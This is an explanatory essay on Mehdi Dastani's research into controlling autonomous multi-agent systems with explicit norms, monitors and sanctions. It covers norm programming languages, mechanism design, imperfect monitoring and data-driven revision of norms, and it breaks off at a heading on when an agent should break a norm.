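# Mehdi Dastani on explicit norms as constraints for responsible autonomous AI

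## What Dastani claims, and where he has said it

Mehdi Dastani is professor of artificial intelligence at Utrecht University. He holds master's degrees in computer science (1991) and philosophy (1992) from the University of Amsterdam, according to his speaker page on Underline, *Mehdi Dastani*. He joined Utrecht in 2001, became professor in 2018 and has chaired its Intelligent Systems group since 2022, according to the university's interview with him, *‘We were seen as programmers rather than proper researchers’*. He studies multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots act in a shared environment, and much of his work concerns how people can control them. His approach borrows from the way societies regulate people. It involves specifying what the machines must and must not do, monitoring their behaviour, and blocking or penalising violations.

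A railway can illustrate all the parts of this scheme. An agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, and in this example the passenger is the agent. A norm is an explicit statement of what agents must, may or must not do, often with a condition and a deadline, such as "anyone who travels must hold a valid ticket before departure". The railway can enforce this norm with a gate that opens only for ticket holders. Researchers call this regimentation, which makes violations impossible. Alternatively, the railway can leave the platform open and send an inspector through the train to fine passengers without tickets. The fine is a sanction, a penalty that follows a violation but doesn't prevent it. The inspector also acts as a monitor, the component that observes behaviour and detects violations.

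A gate stops fare dodgers, but it also stops a woman running to reach a hospital. An inspector lets her travel and fines her, but the fine deters other people only as well as the inspection works. If the fine is €50 and the inspector checks one journey in ten, a passenger who cares only about money expects to lose €5 on each unpaid trip, and will buy a €4 ticket but not an €8 one. Detection is therefore a research subject of its own. In *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith study it across fields as different as biology, computer security and law, using a looser notion of a norm as expected behaviour in a social setting.

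### Four claims

Dastani makes four independent claims. First, norms are explicit, so people can inspect them. Second, norms are external to the agent, so an operator can regulate a program without examining its internals or rebuilding it. Third, sanctions steer agents without removing their autonomy. Fourth, people can change a norm when it fails to produce what they wanted from the system as a whole, such as smooth traffic rather than a quick trip for one driver.

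The evidence that would count against each claim is fairly clear. A readable norm is of little use if the monitor checks something else. Control from outside fails if enforcement requires access to the agent's internals. A sanction effectively blocks an action if it is so heavy that no agent would ever choose to incur it, and it controls nothing if agents ignore it. Revised norms have to work better than the ones they replace.

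In the interviews and university articles that quote him on AI, Dastani says little about explicit norms, and his quoted remarks never contain the word "norm". He comes closest in *Integrated learning and reasoning in intelligent systems* (2024), an interview with ict-research.nl, where he asks of intelligent systems, "how can their behaviors be influenced through interventions in their social settings?" This is the idea of control from outside, but he presents it as a research question, not a result. He also describes a project in The Hague Southwest, a district of some 80,000 inhabitants, where the municipality wanted to introduce on-demand buses to reduce car use. His group built 80,000 synthetic residents with realistic demographics and travel habits, simulated their response to the buses, and looked for factors that would encourage people to use them. Under that plan, the municipality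 would change residents' surroundings but leave them free to keep their cars. The project illustrates a way of thinking but does not test it on AI, because the simulated agents represented humans.

In *Unboxing the black box of AI*, an undated Utrecht University article, Dastani says that future AI is "much more than learning from patterns extracted from big data" and that it also needs rich representations and correct reasoning. This supports the claim about explicit norms only loosely, because someone can favour explicit representation in general without having a view about written norms.

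The evidence for Dastani's claims about sanctions and norm revision is in papers he wrote with others, starting with the 2008 work on norm programs. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), one of the later papers, reports a method for rewriting norms using records of what agents did. These papers can be stronger evidence than an interview because they contain definitions and experiments, but because he had co-authors, some sentences may not reflect his personal convictions.

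### The public record, 2019 to 2026

On 6 March 2019 Dastani gave a public lecture for Studium Generale, Utrecht's programme of talks for a general audience. The announcement, Studium Generale's *A different state of mind* (2019), is mostly about emotion. It explains that someone who is hopeful but unsure of passing an exam behaves differently from someone who is sad because they know they will fail, and Dastani was to discuss how designers of AI should take that into account. The announcement mentions norms once, alongside responsibilities and emotions, as things that drive an autonomous system's decisions. This treats a norm as something an agent reasons with rather than something others enforce on it. His official profile, Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. M.M. (Mehdi) Dastani*, lists both agents that reason about norms and "norm enforcement, monitoring and control".

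The same profile gives the title of his inaugural lecture, "Controllable Artificial Intelligence: A Human-centered Approach". The lecture probably took place around 8 November 2021, when Ponson (2021) posted a link to the university's event page for it on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. No text or recording of the lecture has been found, and the title alone is not enough to establish what he argued.

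A second talk on the theme is a little better documented. Dastani was a keynote speaker at IntelliSys, a conference in Amsterdam, on 8 September 2023, according to SAIConference's *Agenda* (2023). The organisers put the lecture on YouTube as "Mastering Controllable AI: Ensuring Safe Autonomy", but no transcript has been found. Class Central's *Mastering Controllable AI*, an online course catalogue entry, describes a 48-minute lecture on norm-based mechanisms that monitor autonomous systems and intervene in their behaviour, with a role for social laws, norms and sanctions. This description closely matches the co-authored papers, but it is promotional copy by an unnamed writer ("thought-provoking", "groundbreaking"). It is evidence that he spoke on norm-based control in 2023, but it doesn't include his arguments for it.

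Dastani's remarks in the black-box article are more general. Its writer paraphrases his view that humans must remain in control of AI technology but doesn't say how. The 2024 interview is mostly about a different goal, a single framework for learning and deliberate reasoning.

The most recent item is a late-night radio conversation with the presenter Bram van Diemen on 12 November 2026. The headline of NPO Radio 1's *Hoogleraar kunstmatige intelligentie Mehdi Dastani* (2026) quotes him, in Dutch, as saying that "companies bear the responsibility to keep AI under control". The broadcaster marks the audio as unavailable. Besides the headline, the page has a summary of the programme and one quotation, in which he says that a racing heart and sweaty hands help people focus at tense moments and that AI has no equivalent. According to the summary, there are enough ways to control and curb AI, but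 society has to discuss them, and there is no room to do so while power lies mainly with the big technology companies. The programme makers wrote the summary, and it may not represent his views fairly.

The headline addresses who has to do the controlling, which the technical work tends to leave out. Somebody must write the norms, run the monitor and set the sanctions, and somebody must answer for the damage when these fail. One sentence isn't enough to tell which of these jobs Dastani would give to companies. If he means all of them, the firm that profits from an agent also polices it, which is a weaker arrangement than a railway under a public regulator. In an earlier interview for Utrecht University's anniversary, he names the influence of big tech, addictive social media and disinformation among the developments that alarm him, and traces his alertness to having left Iran during its war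 with Iraq.

### Who answers for the outcome

Dastani has written much more fully about responsibility. In *Responsibility of AI Systems*, Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) survey attempts to make "who is responsible?" precise enough for a computer to reason about. They focus on particular causal statements, such as that John caused the accident, and call the corresponding notion actual responsibility. They leave out general causal statements, such as that smoking causes cancer, along with the questions about biased data that are usually called responsible AI. Actual responsibility can look backward, to harm that has already happened, or forward, to a task. For example, two people are responsible for supplying a hospital with masks if they are able to prevent any shortage.

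There are two main ways to model responsibility. The event-oriented approach, which goes back to Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern in 2004, is based on whether the outcome would have happened without a given event. When causes overlap, an event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other events that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. For example, Billy and Sue each throw a stone at a bottle, and either stone is enough to shatter it. Neither throw is the cause on its own, because the bottle would have shattered without it. But without Billy's throw, the outcome would depend on Sue's, so k is 1 and her throw is responsible to degree 1/2, as is his.

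The agent-oriented approach, which Dastani developed with Nils Bulling in 2013, looks at what agents had the power to prevent. A group is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. the outcome came about;
2. the group had joint actions that would have prevented it, whatever everyone else did;
3. no smaller part of the group had that power.

Neither Billy nor Sue could have saved the bottle alone, because the other might still have thrown. They could have saved it together, so under this definition they are responsible as a pair.

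Dastani and Yazdanpanah illustrate the difference with two self-driving cars, blue and red, heading for a pedestrian called Alice at a crossroads. Red can see her clearly, but a building hides her from blue. If blue hits her just before red would have, a model that counts events makes each car responsible to degree 1/2, whatever either car knew. Later agent-oriented models instead base responsibility on what each car could have done with the information it had. If red warns blue and both drive on, they share responsibility equally. If red sends no warning and hits Alice itself, red alone is responsible. If red sends no warning and blue hits her, blue has an excuse because it had no strategy that it could have known to follow, and the model can hold the two cars responsible only as a group. Whether blue's ignorance excuses it also depends on whether it could have found out about Alice, for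 instance by querying a camera on the building.

Judging a group responsible raises the further difficulty of dividing that responsibility among its members, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Dastani and Yazdanpanah point to numerical measures for this. In a parliament, for example, one can weigh a party's share by the votes it controls.

They argue that responsibility should depend on what an agent knows, what it wants, and the norms in force, including how those norms are enforced and whether the agent is aware of the enforcement. The formal models they survey handle knowledge, but they write that motives and norms still need work. In one of their cases, the blue car could have spared Alice by leaving the road, but a traffic law forbids that. They ask whether the law excuses the car, and what follows if the law provides for violations by attaching a heavy payment to them.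 They settle neither question, and they leave real verdicts to the courts, with formal tools in a supporting role.

One possible answer comes from a condition they adopt from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, that a responsible agent must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. A crash barrier along the road would have removed that opportunity, whereas a fine would only have put a price on it. If this is right, the choice between regimentation and sanctions affects both how often agents break a norm and whether they can be blamed for it, since an agent under sanctions keeps its alternatives.

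Dastani and Yazdanpanah close the overview with a proposal that fits less easily with external control. They want to embed models of responsibility in the reasoning of AI systems, so that a system can work out beforehand whether it would have to answer for an outcome. They also suggest using the degree of blame as a signal in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. This proposal narrows the claim that norms stand outside the agent but does not contradict it. A fine deters only a passenger who has heard of fines or has paid one, so even when the norm, the monitor and the sanction are all external, the agent itself must be able to take them into account.

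### Morals inside the machine

Machine ethics aims to give machines their own capacity for moral reasoning, so that they behave well without outside enforcement. This capacity would also work where no monitor is looking and where nobody thought to write a norm. But people would lose a text that they can read and amend, and would have to trust the machine's judgement.

The remark on this question in Utrecht University's black-box article comes from Jan Broersen, not Dastani. Broersen is a philosopher who chairs Utrecht's group on human-centred AI with Dastani. He has more confidence in models built on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, than in models that have to learn ethical behaviour through machine learning. He says a self-driving car could use such a logic to work out when it may break a traffic law, for example to rush someone to hospital, and he presents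 this as a basis for machine ethics. His approach, like that of the co-authored work on norms, calls for explicit rules, but he would have the car itself reason from them. Whether people write the rules or a system learns them is a separate choice from whether the rules are applied inside the agent or outside it. For example, a monitor outside the agent could be trained on examples.

In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023), a philosopher of technology at Delft, argues that artificial moral agents may well reduce human control. Unlike older technology, he reasons, AI contains agents that act without human interference, respond to their surroundings and adapt. How such a system behaves depends on how it has evolved since its makers finished it. Better design can reduce the unintended consequences that come from carelessness, but not those that come from things nobody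 could have known or from future events and choices. Machine ethicists hope that a system with moral capacities will keep its own evolution within bounds.

Van de Poel has two objections. First, he writes that artificial moral intelligence is a long way off, partly because nobody fully understands what human moral capacity consists of. If responsible AI required it, the right response would be a moratorium on AI. Second, even a working moral agent would not remove ignorance or the openness of the future, and it would add complexity. He thinks the history of technology suggests that systems built to control their environment better often become more tightly coupled, and so more vulnerable to unforeseen events. The second objection is more durable because it does not depend on the current state of the art. But it is a generalisation from history, and he does not measure how much complexity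 a moral module would add or how much harm it might prevent.

This objection also applies in part to Dastani's approach. Monitors and sanctions are extra components too, and agents that adapt to sanctions may do so in ways nobody intended. But people can rewrite or suspend an external norm without changing the agent, whereas a faulty moral faculty is part of the system they are trying to correct.

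Van de Poel asks for that kind of correction. He wants people to monitor how AI systems evolve and to be able to reverse it, for instance by returning to a stored earlier version. He proposes that designers build in "meta-values" such as reversibility, transparency and accountability as hard constraints that no later adaptation can remove. In Dastani's vocabulary, these are closer to a gate than to a fine. Van de Poel reserves them for the conditions of human control, so they need not conflict with the claim that norms should be open to change. He writes that what counts as harm or as fair varies with context and over time, and he leaves such values to a lower level where people can adjust them, which is where revisable norms like Dastani's would belong.

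## Writing norms as programs and choosing sanctions, 2008 to 2018

People can change a norm without changing the agent only if the norm is a separate piece of software. In 2008, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues presented a programming language for writing such software in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*. The earlier tools ISLANDER and AMELI, which developers used together to build rule-governed "electronic institutions", made every violation impossible. S-MOISE+, an earlier platform for organising agents, allowed violations but had no built-in response to them. The 2008 language lets programmers either block violations or punish them, and its designers defined mathematically what each rule does when a program runs.

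### A train station as a program

Their example is a train station with one passenger. The program separates brute facts, which describe the physical situation, from institutional facts, which describe how that situation stands under the norms. "The passenger is on the platform" is a brute fact, and "a violation has occurred" is an institutional one. Four rules from the program, in slightly simplified notation, show how the two are connected:

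| Kind of rule | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | {not at platform} enter {at platform} | A passenger who is off the platform and enters is then on it |
| Counts-as | {at platform, not ticket} ⇒ {viol1} | Being on the platform without a ticket counts as violation 1 |
| Blocking | {in train, not ticket} ⇒ {viol⊥} | Being on the train without a ticket must never happen |
| Sanction | {viol1} ⇒ {fined10} | Violation 1 brings a fine of €10 |

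Whenever the passenger tries to do something, the program goes through the same steps:

1. It checks that the action is possible in the current situation.
2. It works out the brute facts that would result.
3. It applies the counts-as and blocking rules to those facts until they yield nothing new.
4. If viol⊥ is among the results, the action does not take place.
5. Otherwise the action takes effect, and the sanction rules add any fines to the brute facts.

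If the passenger reaches the platform without a ticket, the program records violation 1 and fines her. It then blocks her from boarding, because she would be on the train without a ticket. She can still buy a ticket on the platform, because the rule for buying one requires only that she has none, and then board. Once she has a ticket, the violation disappears, because the program recomputes violations after every action, but the fine remains. A second offence would not add another fine, because "fined10" can only be true or false, unless somebody writes extra rules to count offences.

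The passenger's program doesn't have to understand norms, and the station's programmer doesn't have to know how that program works. This supports Dastani's claim that norms can exist outside the agent. But the norm program has unusual power over the passenger because it decides what her actions do. In software, it can easily create a gate by not updating her position. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018) explain in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* that an enforcer can block agents from outside, by ignoring their actions or undoing the effects, only if it controls those effects. A road authority has no such control over a car that is already moving. Developers who control the agent's choices can block forbidden actions earlier. Action masking does this for learning agents by removing those actions before the agent chooses.

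The language also assumes that every action is visible to the program and that the system is closed, so unknown agents cannot join. It leaves out norms with deadlines, which Dastani and colleagues listed as future work.

### What a designer can prove

The language comes with a logic for checking a program before anyone runs it. The logic is a variant of propositional dynamic logic, in which "[action] φ" means that φ holds after every way of performing the action. Dastani and colleagues use it to state three properties of the station:

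- Entering without a ticket results in violation 1 and a fine.
- A passenger who first buys a ticket if she has none, and then enters, can reach the platform without a fine.
- A passenger without a ticket cannot enter and then board.

They write the last property as [enter; embark] ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, which no situation can make true. The formula therefore means that nobody can complete the sequence. This follows because neither entering nor boarding gives the passenger a ticket, so the sequence would end with her on the train without one. The blocking rule turns that into viol⊥, which an axiom of the logic equates with a contradiction. They also show that the logic can prove all true statements about such programs, and only those.

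A designer who had forgotten the blocking rule would discover the mistake while attempting this proof, before any passenger used the system. But the general method takes the agents' sequences of actions as given, and here the authors assume that the passenger enters and then boards. Verification therefore needs some account of what an agent might do, even though enforcement can treat the agent as a black box.

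Blocking and punishing also differ in how much the designer can guarantee. Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, show that blocking is guaranteed to work because the program checks the blocking rules before each action takes effect. Sanctions have no such guarantee, because a sanction changes the facts and the new facts may violate another rule. For example, a fine may leave a passenger in debt, which another rule treats as a violation, but the debt appears after the program has finished checking.

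Aştefănoaei and colleagues also distinguish societies by when the rules are checked. In an "autocratic" society, the program checks them after every action. In the "most liberal" one, the monitor runs separately at its own pace, and the designer has to add the assumption that it eventually gets a turn. They built a prototype in Maude, a system for executing logical rules, and used its model checker, which searches through a program's possible runs, to test whether particular programs block and punish as intended.

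### Sanctions as changes to a game

None of these proofs shows whether passengers will buy tickets, which depends on what they want and how much they mind the fine. Bulling and Dastani (2016) approach this question in *Norm-based mechanism design*. They use mechanism design, the part of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested players produce the outcome a designer wants.

The following example does not come from their work. Two drivers each choose between the main road and a shortcut through a village. The table gives the benefit to driver A, then to driver B.

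| | B takes the main road | B takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the main road** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **A takes the shortcut** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

A is better off on the shortcut whatever B does, getting 8 instead of 6 if B takes the main road and 4 instead of 3 if B takes the shortcut. The same is true of B, so both take the shortcut and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had taken the main road.

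If the village bans the shortcut and fines everyone who uses it, any fine above 2 makes the main road the better choice in every case, because even a driver alone on the shortcut ends up with less than 6. With a fine of 1.5, one driver takes the shortcut and the other takes the main road. A driver alone on the shortcut gets 6.5 instead of 6, but a second driver who joins gets 2.5 instead of 3.

These outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. In an earlier version of the theory, *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (2011), Bulling and Dastani require every Nash equilibrium of the game to show the wanted behaviour. A fine of exactly 2 fails this test. With that fine, it is an equilibrium for both drivers to take the main road, but also for one to take the shortcut, since that driver gets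 6 either way. The definition has a loophole, because a set of norms also passes if it produces a game with no equilibrium in the kind of strategy they consider, even though there is then no prediction of what agents will do.

In their games, all agents act at once at each step, and the combined actions determine the next state. Each agent has a ranked list of statements about whole runs of the system, written in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each statement has a number, and the agent's payoff is the number for the first statement on the list that is true of the run. A driver's list might give 8 for "eventually arrives and never pays a fine", 5 for "eventually arrives" and 0 for anything else. The designer states which runs are acceptable for each combination of preferences the agents might have, and the same norms must work for every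 combination.

On this account, a fine works only if the agent's list refers to it. Bulling and Dastani suggest modelling agents that are indifferent to sanctions by letting sanctions change only facts those agents do not care about. They also admit that if norms can change any fact agents care about, the designer can steer the agents almost at will, so a realistic model would restrict which facts a sanction may change.

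In one of their examples, two agents each show heads or tails. Under one set of preferences, both gain when the coins differ, an outcome the designer wants to prevent. The designer marks a mismatch as a violation, with a sanction that removes a fact one agent needs for its payoff. But in the resulting game, the agents can no longer choose a mismatch at all. Because the rule is written as a sanction but makes the violation impossible, the example doesn't support the claim that sanctions leave agents free.

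### How hard it is to find the right norms

Bulling and Dastani prove that deciding whether a given set of norms and sanctions produces the wanted behaviour in every Nash equilibrium is Π₂ᴾ-complete. Deciding whether any such set exists is Σ₃ᴾ-complete.

These labels refer to levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly difficult classes of problems. The first level contains NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. To check a given set of norms, the designer must show that *for every* combination of strategies that leads to unwanted behaviour, *there is* an agent that would gain by switching. That alternation puts the problem on the second level. Searching for norms adds another step in front (*there is* a set of norms such that *for every* combination, and so on), which takes the problem to the third level. "Complete" means that a problem is as hard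 as any other on its level. The 2016 article places its fuller framework on the same two levels and notes that related problems are about as hard.

The results measure difficulty against the number of states, which can be enormous, since twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations. However, these results describe worst cases. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, an overview that Dastani co-wrote, observe that problems can be manageable in practice even when their worst case is very hard. They add that researchers had tried the norm-checking tools of the time only on small case studies.

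Knowing the agents' preferences may be a bigger obstacle than the computation. A designer cannot directly observe how a human driver, or a program that another company wrote, ranks its goals. If the designer leaves out a preference that some agent has, the proof does not cover that agent. An operator could instead adjust the fine after watching what drivers do, as later work on changing sanctions at run time does. Nash equilibrium also covers only one agent changing its strategy at a time. It does not cover drivers who agree to break a rule together, and Bulling and Dastani left resistance to groups for later research.

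Another assumption is that agents respond to the sanction. In the short companion paper *Normative Programs and Normative Mechanism Design*, Bulling and Dastani (2011) allow for agents that have no access to the norms. A fine cannot deter such an agent before it has paid one.

### When the monitor misses violations

So far the village has caught every driver on the shortcut. If it catches only half of them, the fine has to exceed 4 to deter a risk-neutral driver, who cares only about the average result and so discounts the fine as the fare dodger did. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 20. Raising fines makes up for poor detection only as long as drivers can pay. When one in ten is caught, a driver with only 10 to lose risks an average loss of at most 1, so no fine will be enough to deter that driver.

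Drivers also act on the detection rate they believe in, which may not be the real one. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, illustrate this with a simulated parking problem. An agent crosses a grid of 25 cells, one of which is a no-parking zone. Stopping there brings a reward of 0.5 if nobody notices and a penalty of 1 if somebody does. The researchers trained eleven agents, each under a different detection rate from 0 to 100 per cent, and then put them all in a world where the rate was 50 per cent. Agents that had expected less detection did worse than they expected in the no-parking cell, which gave them a reason to change their behaviour. An agent that expects too much detection may stay away from the cell and so never find out that it was wrong. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest that a regulator could exploit this by enforcing a norm strictly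 when agents arrive and relaxing later. This would save money as long as the agents did not explore.

A monitor may also be unable to tell a violation from lawful behaviour. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, use the example of a ring road with a limit of 60 mph between two points. Cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, but the speed camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. Their solution is to replace the norm with a weaker one that the camera can check:

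| Speed | Under the 60 mph norm | What the camera detects | Under the weaker norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | complies | 70 or less | complies |
| 70 mph | violates | 70 or less | complies |
| 80 mph | violates | over 70 | violates |

The weaker norm misses drivers at 70 but never leads to a driver at 60 being punished. Alechina and colleagues give a general method for constructing such a norm. For a prohibition, they narrow the triggering condition and the forbidden behaviour to cases the monitor can detect with certainty, and end the prohibition as soon as its deadline might have passed. For an obligation, they accept anything that might count as fulfilling it, and find a violation only when the deadline has certainly passed. They prove that, among norms that the monitor can fully check and that never lead to unfair punishment, none catches more violations. The computation can take time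 exponential in the size of the norms, and they show that the problem is hard, so a much faster general method is unlikely.

They chose to miss some violations rather than punish anyone unfairly, which makes sense for speeding fines. For a rule against opening a valve in a chemical plant, a designer might well prefer false alarms to missed violations, and would need to approximate the norm in the other direction.

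The method also complicates the claim that people can inspect explicit norms. A resident can read the 60 mph limit on the sign, but nobody enforces it between 60 and 70 mph, and a driver who knows this will drive at 70. Alechina and colleagues recognise this and argue that agents and designers both need to know which norm is in force. The weaker norm is also explicit, so the operator can publish it, and the designer can then ask whether a 70 mph limit would still give the village what it wanted.

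Other norms are harder to put in a form a monitor can check. Another of their examples is a university rule that lecturers must return feedback by a deadline. Software can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the assignment, but a lecturer could pass that check with useless comments.

### Who does the monitoring

In *Monitoring norms*, Dastani and colleagues set out two remedies for a monitor with too little information: give it more or weaken the norm. They also report that most systems for norm-governed agents treat the monitor as an abstract component and seldom implement one. Their examples include ISLANDER, AMELI and MOISE+, the model behind S-MOISE+. This is a serious gap in work that relies on sanctions.

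Monitoring also takes resources. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, challenges the common assumption that it takes none or that monitors have unlimited resources. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, warn more generally that a norm may be enforceable in theory but not in practice. Dastani and colleagues think that complete monitoring may be infeasible for very large systems, and that operators may have to settle for a known probability of catching a violation. They note that this could affect the design of the sanctions, which in the village would mean a higher fine.

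A single central monitor is also a single point of failure, and it is a security risk because it gathers everyone's data. Several monitors can share the work, but they have to exchange messages and may detect violations only after a delay. If the agents monitor themselves, they must use their own resources to do it, and they may have reasons to report inaccurately, for example if they regularly violate the norm.

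## When norms are incomplete: revision from data and its critics, 2020 to 2025

In 2020, *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, described how designers struggle to write norms that achieve a system's objectives in every context, because agents interact unpredictably in uncertain surroundings. For example, a village that fines drivers for using a shortcut cannot be sure in advance that the fine will keep traffic moving.

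Norms are hard to design partly because people often want things a norm cannot directly require. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision*, observe that design is especially hard when nothing links the language of the objectives to the language of the norms. The 2022 journal version of *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example. A road authority wants to avoid collisions but cannot simply forbid them, because they depend partly on other drivers and the weather. It can forbid things the driver controls, such as high speed, and see whether collisions become rarer.

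In Dastani's anniversary interview, Utrecht University's writer explains that Dastani's group's early work on building intelligent systems from logic had a limit, because logical models cannot be extended endlessly with rules that create exceptions to other rules. The group therefore began to experiment with reinforcement learning. The wording is the writer's and concerns reasoning inside an agent, not norms outside it, but written norms can also accumulate exceptions. A railway that excuses a passenger rushing to hospital soon needs a rule about what counts as an emergency, and then another about false claims.

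Dastani and his co-authors have developed two methods that use observation to make up for limited foresight, one by changing the fine and the other by rewriting the norm.

### Changing the fine

The 2020 method runs while the system is operating. A program supervises the road in a repeating loop:

1. It enforces the current fines and records, for each traffic condition, whether drivers obeyed each norm and whether the road met its objectives.
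2. It uses these records to train a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The network can estimate, for instance, how likely traffic is to keep moving on a crowded road if drivers obey the speed limit.
3. If the chance of meeting the objectives is below a level the designer has set, the program picks the traffic condition with the worst results.
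4. It works out which norms drivers should break less often in that condition, and which they should break more often.
5. It looks for the nearest untried set of fines that could produce this change, and starts again.

Step 4 allows for more violations because a norm can do harm when everyone obeys it. Step 5 relies on an estimate of what drivers would pay to break a norm. In one of the test populations, a quarter of drivers would pay up to 2 units, a quarter would pay up to 1, and half would pay nothing. With no fine, every driver has a reason to break the norm. A fine of 1 leaves half of them with a reason, a fine of 2 leaves a quarter, and a fine of 3 leaves none.

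Dell'Anna and colleagues compare six strategies for step 4. The simplest, naive synergy, checks whether the objectives are more likely to be met when drivers obey a norm or when they break it, and recommends fewer or more violations accordingly. The most precise, n-CPT sensitivity analysis, calculates a combined set of changes to the violation rates of all the norms. It might recommend raising one rate by 20 percentage points and cutting another by 50.

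The researchers tested the strategies in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a two-lane ring road with two norms, a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The objectives were short trips and few stationary cars. Each norm could carry a fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the fines could differ between light traffic with an obstacle and heavy traffic without one, giving 256 possible settings. They ran twelve experiments, one for each combination of three driver mixes and four pairs of limits, and started each strategy from every setting.

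The table shows the average number of revisions the program made before finding an acceptable setting in four of the experiments. The random-search column comes from a formula, not from the paper. If K of the 256 settings are acceptable, a search that picks settings at random without repeats needs (256 − K)/(K + 1) revisions on average.

| Acceptable settings | Random search | Naive synergy | n-CPT sensitivity analysis |
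|---|---|---|---|
| 96 of 256 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 of 256 | 35.7 | 5.5 | 12.4 |
| 4 of 256 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 8.0 |
| 3 of 256 | 63.3 | 20.6 | 12.2 |

In the hardest experiment, n-CPT sensitivity analysis was about five times as fast as random search. In the easiest it barely helped, and in two other easy ones it was slightly slower than random search. Dell'Anna and colleagues report a much larger advantage because they say random search would explore 98.8 per cent of settings in the hardest experiment and 62.5 per cent in the easiest. Those figures are the shares of settings that fail. On average, random search would explore about 25 per cent of settings in the hardest experiment and 1 per cent in the easiest.

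At least in simulation, these results support Dastani's claim that people can improve a system by changing its norms from outside. The program enforced each new set of fines and measured what happened on the simulated road. But the researchers assumed that the monitor had perfect information, that the estimate of drivers' preferences was correct, and that those preferences never changed. They also acknowledge that in some cases no fine will be enough because the norm itself is wrong.

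### Changing the norm

The second method, Data-Driven Norm Revision, rewrites the norm without requiring information about what agents want. It uses traces, which are recorded sequences of states from single runs. In the researchers' example, each trace is one vehicle's journey along ten kilometres of motorway. A person or another program must first label each journey good or bad according to the objectives.

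The method handles prohibitions with three parts: a condition that switches the norm on, a state that the norm then forbids, and a deadline that switches it off. "A car that enters kilometre 2 must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches kilometre 7" is a norm of this kind. The program revises it as follows:

1. It sorts the journeys into those that violate the current norm and those that comply.
2. It collects facts from the relevant moments in those journeys, such as the vehicle's type, position and speed.
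3. It uses these facts to make each part of the norm narrower or broader, which produces a set of candidate norms.
4. It scores each candidate by accuracy, the share of journeys that are either good and permitted or bad and forbidden.
5. It keeps the candidate with the highest score, or the original norm if no candidate beats it.

A designer can ask for a weaker norm that forbids less, a stronger one that forbids more, or an alteration that may do both. The following example of a weaker norm uses invented journeys. The norm at first applies to all vehicles, and the revision adds "truck" to its condition:

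- **Before:** a vehicle that enters kilometre 2 must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches kilometre 7.
- **After:** a truck that enters kilometre 2 must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches kilometre 7.

| Journey | Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 100 km/h throughout | good | violates | complies |
| Truck at 100 km/h throughout | bad, high emissions | violates | violates |
| Car at 70 km/h from kilometre 2 to 7, then faster | good | complies | complies |
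| Car at 60 km/h throughout | bad, too slow | complies | complies |

The original norm judges two of the four journeys correctly, and the new one judges three. Neither forbids the slow car.

The program checks a limited number of candidate norms, so it can miss a better one. It doesn't look for a perfect norm because deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. Revising several norms separately is also risky. In an example the researchers constructed, one revised norm permits every journey and the other forbids them all.

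They tested the method in SUMO with cars and trucks. In each of 100 simulations, 1,500 vehicles drove under a randomly chosen speed norm. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed it, and the rest ignored it, as if they could afford the fine. They labelled a journey good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second. The program received only the labels, not these criteria. For comparison, they also picked a candidate norm at random.

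| Type of revision | Original norm | Random candidate | Best-scoring candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker norm | 54% | 52% | 56% |
| Stronger norm | 54% | 51% | 75% |
| Alteration | 54% | 51% | 78% |

The original norms were poor, which left a lot of room for improvement. A norm that forbade nothing would have scored 52.5 per cent on average, because that share of the journeys was good. The gains were also uneven. Alteration raised accuracy by 24 percentage points on average, but the median gain was only 10, and at least half of the attempts to strengthen a norm produced no gain. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Dell’Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2023) reports an average improvement of about 30 per cent on the journeys the program had used and about 13 per cent on journeys it had not seen. The second figure is the better guide to how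 well a revised norm would work in new traffic.

A more serious weakness is that accuracy measures how well the new norm sorts journeys that drivers made under the old one, and drivers may behave differently once the norm changes. The researchers report that very strict speed limits sometimes caused jams in which even drivers who wanted to speed could not. If every journey is too slow, every journey is bad, and a norm that forbids them all gets a perfect score. These speed norms can only forbid driving faster than a given speed, so the program could respond to a jam by lowering the limit that caused it.

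Enforcing the new norm and measuring the result would expose this mistake, as the 2020 loop does with fines. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues planned to build the rewriting method into that loop, but the accuracy figures above come from a single round of revision.

### When an agent should break a norm

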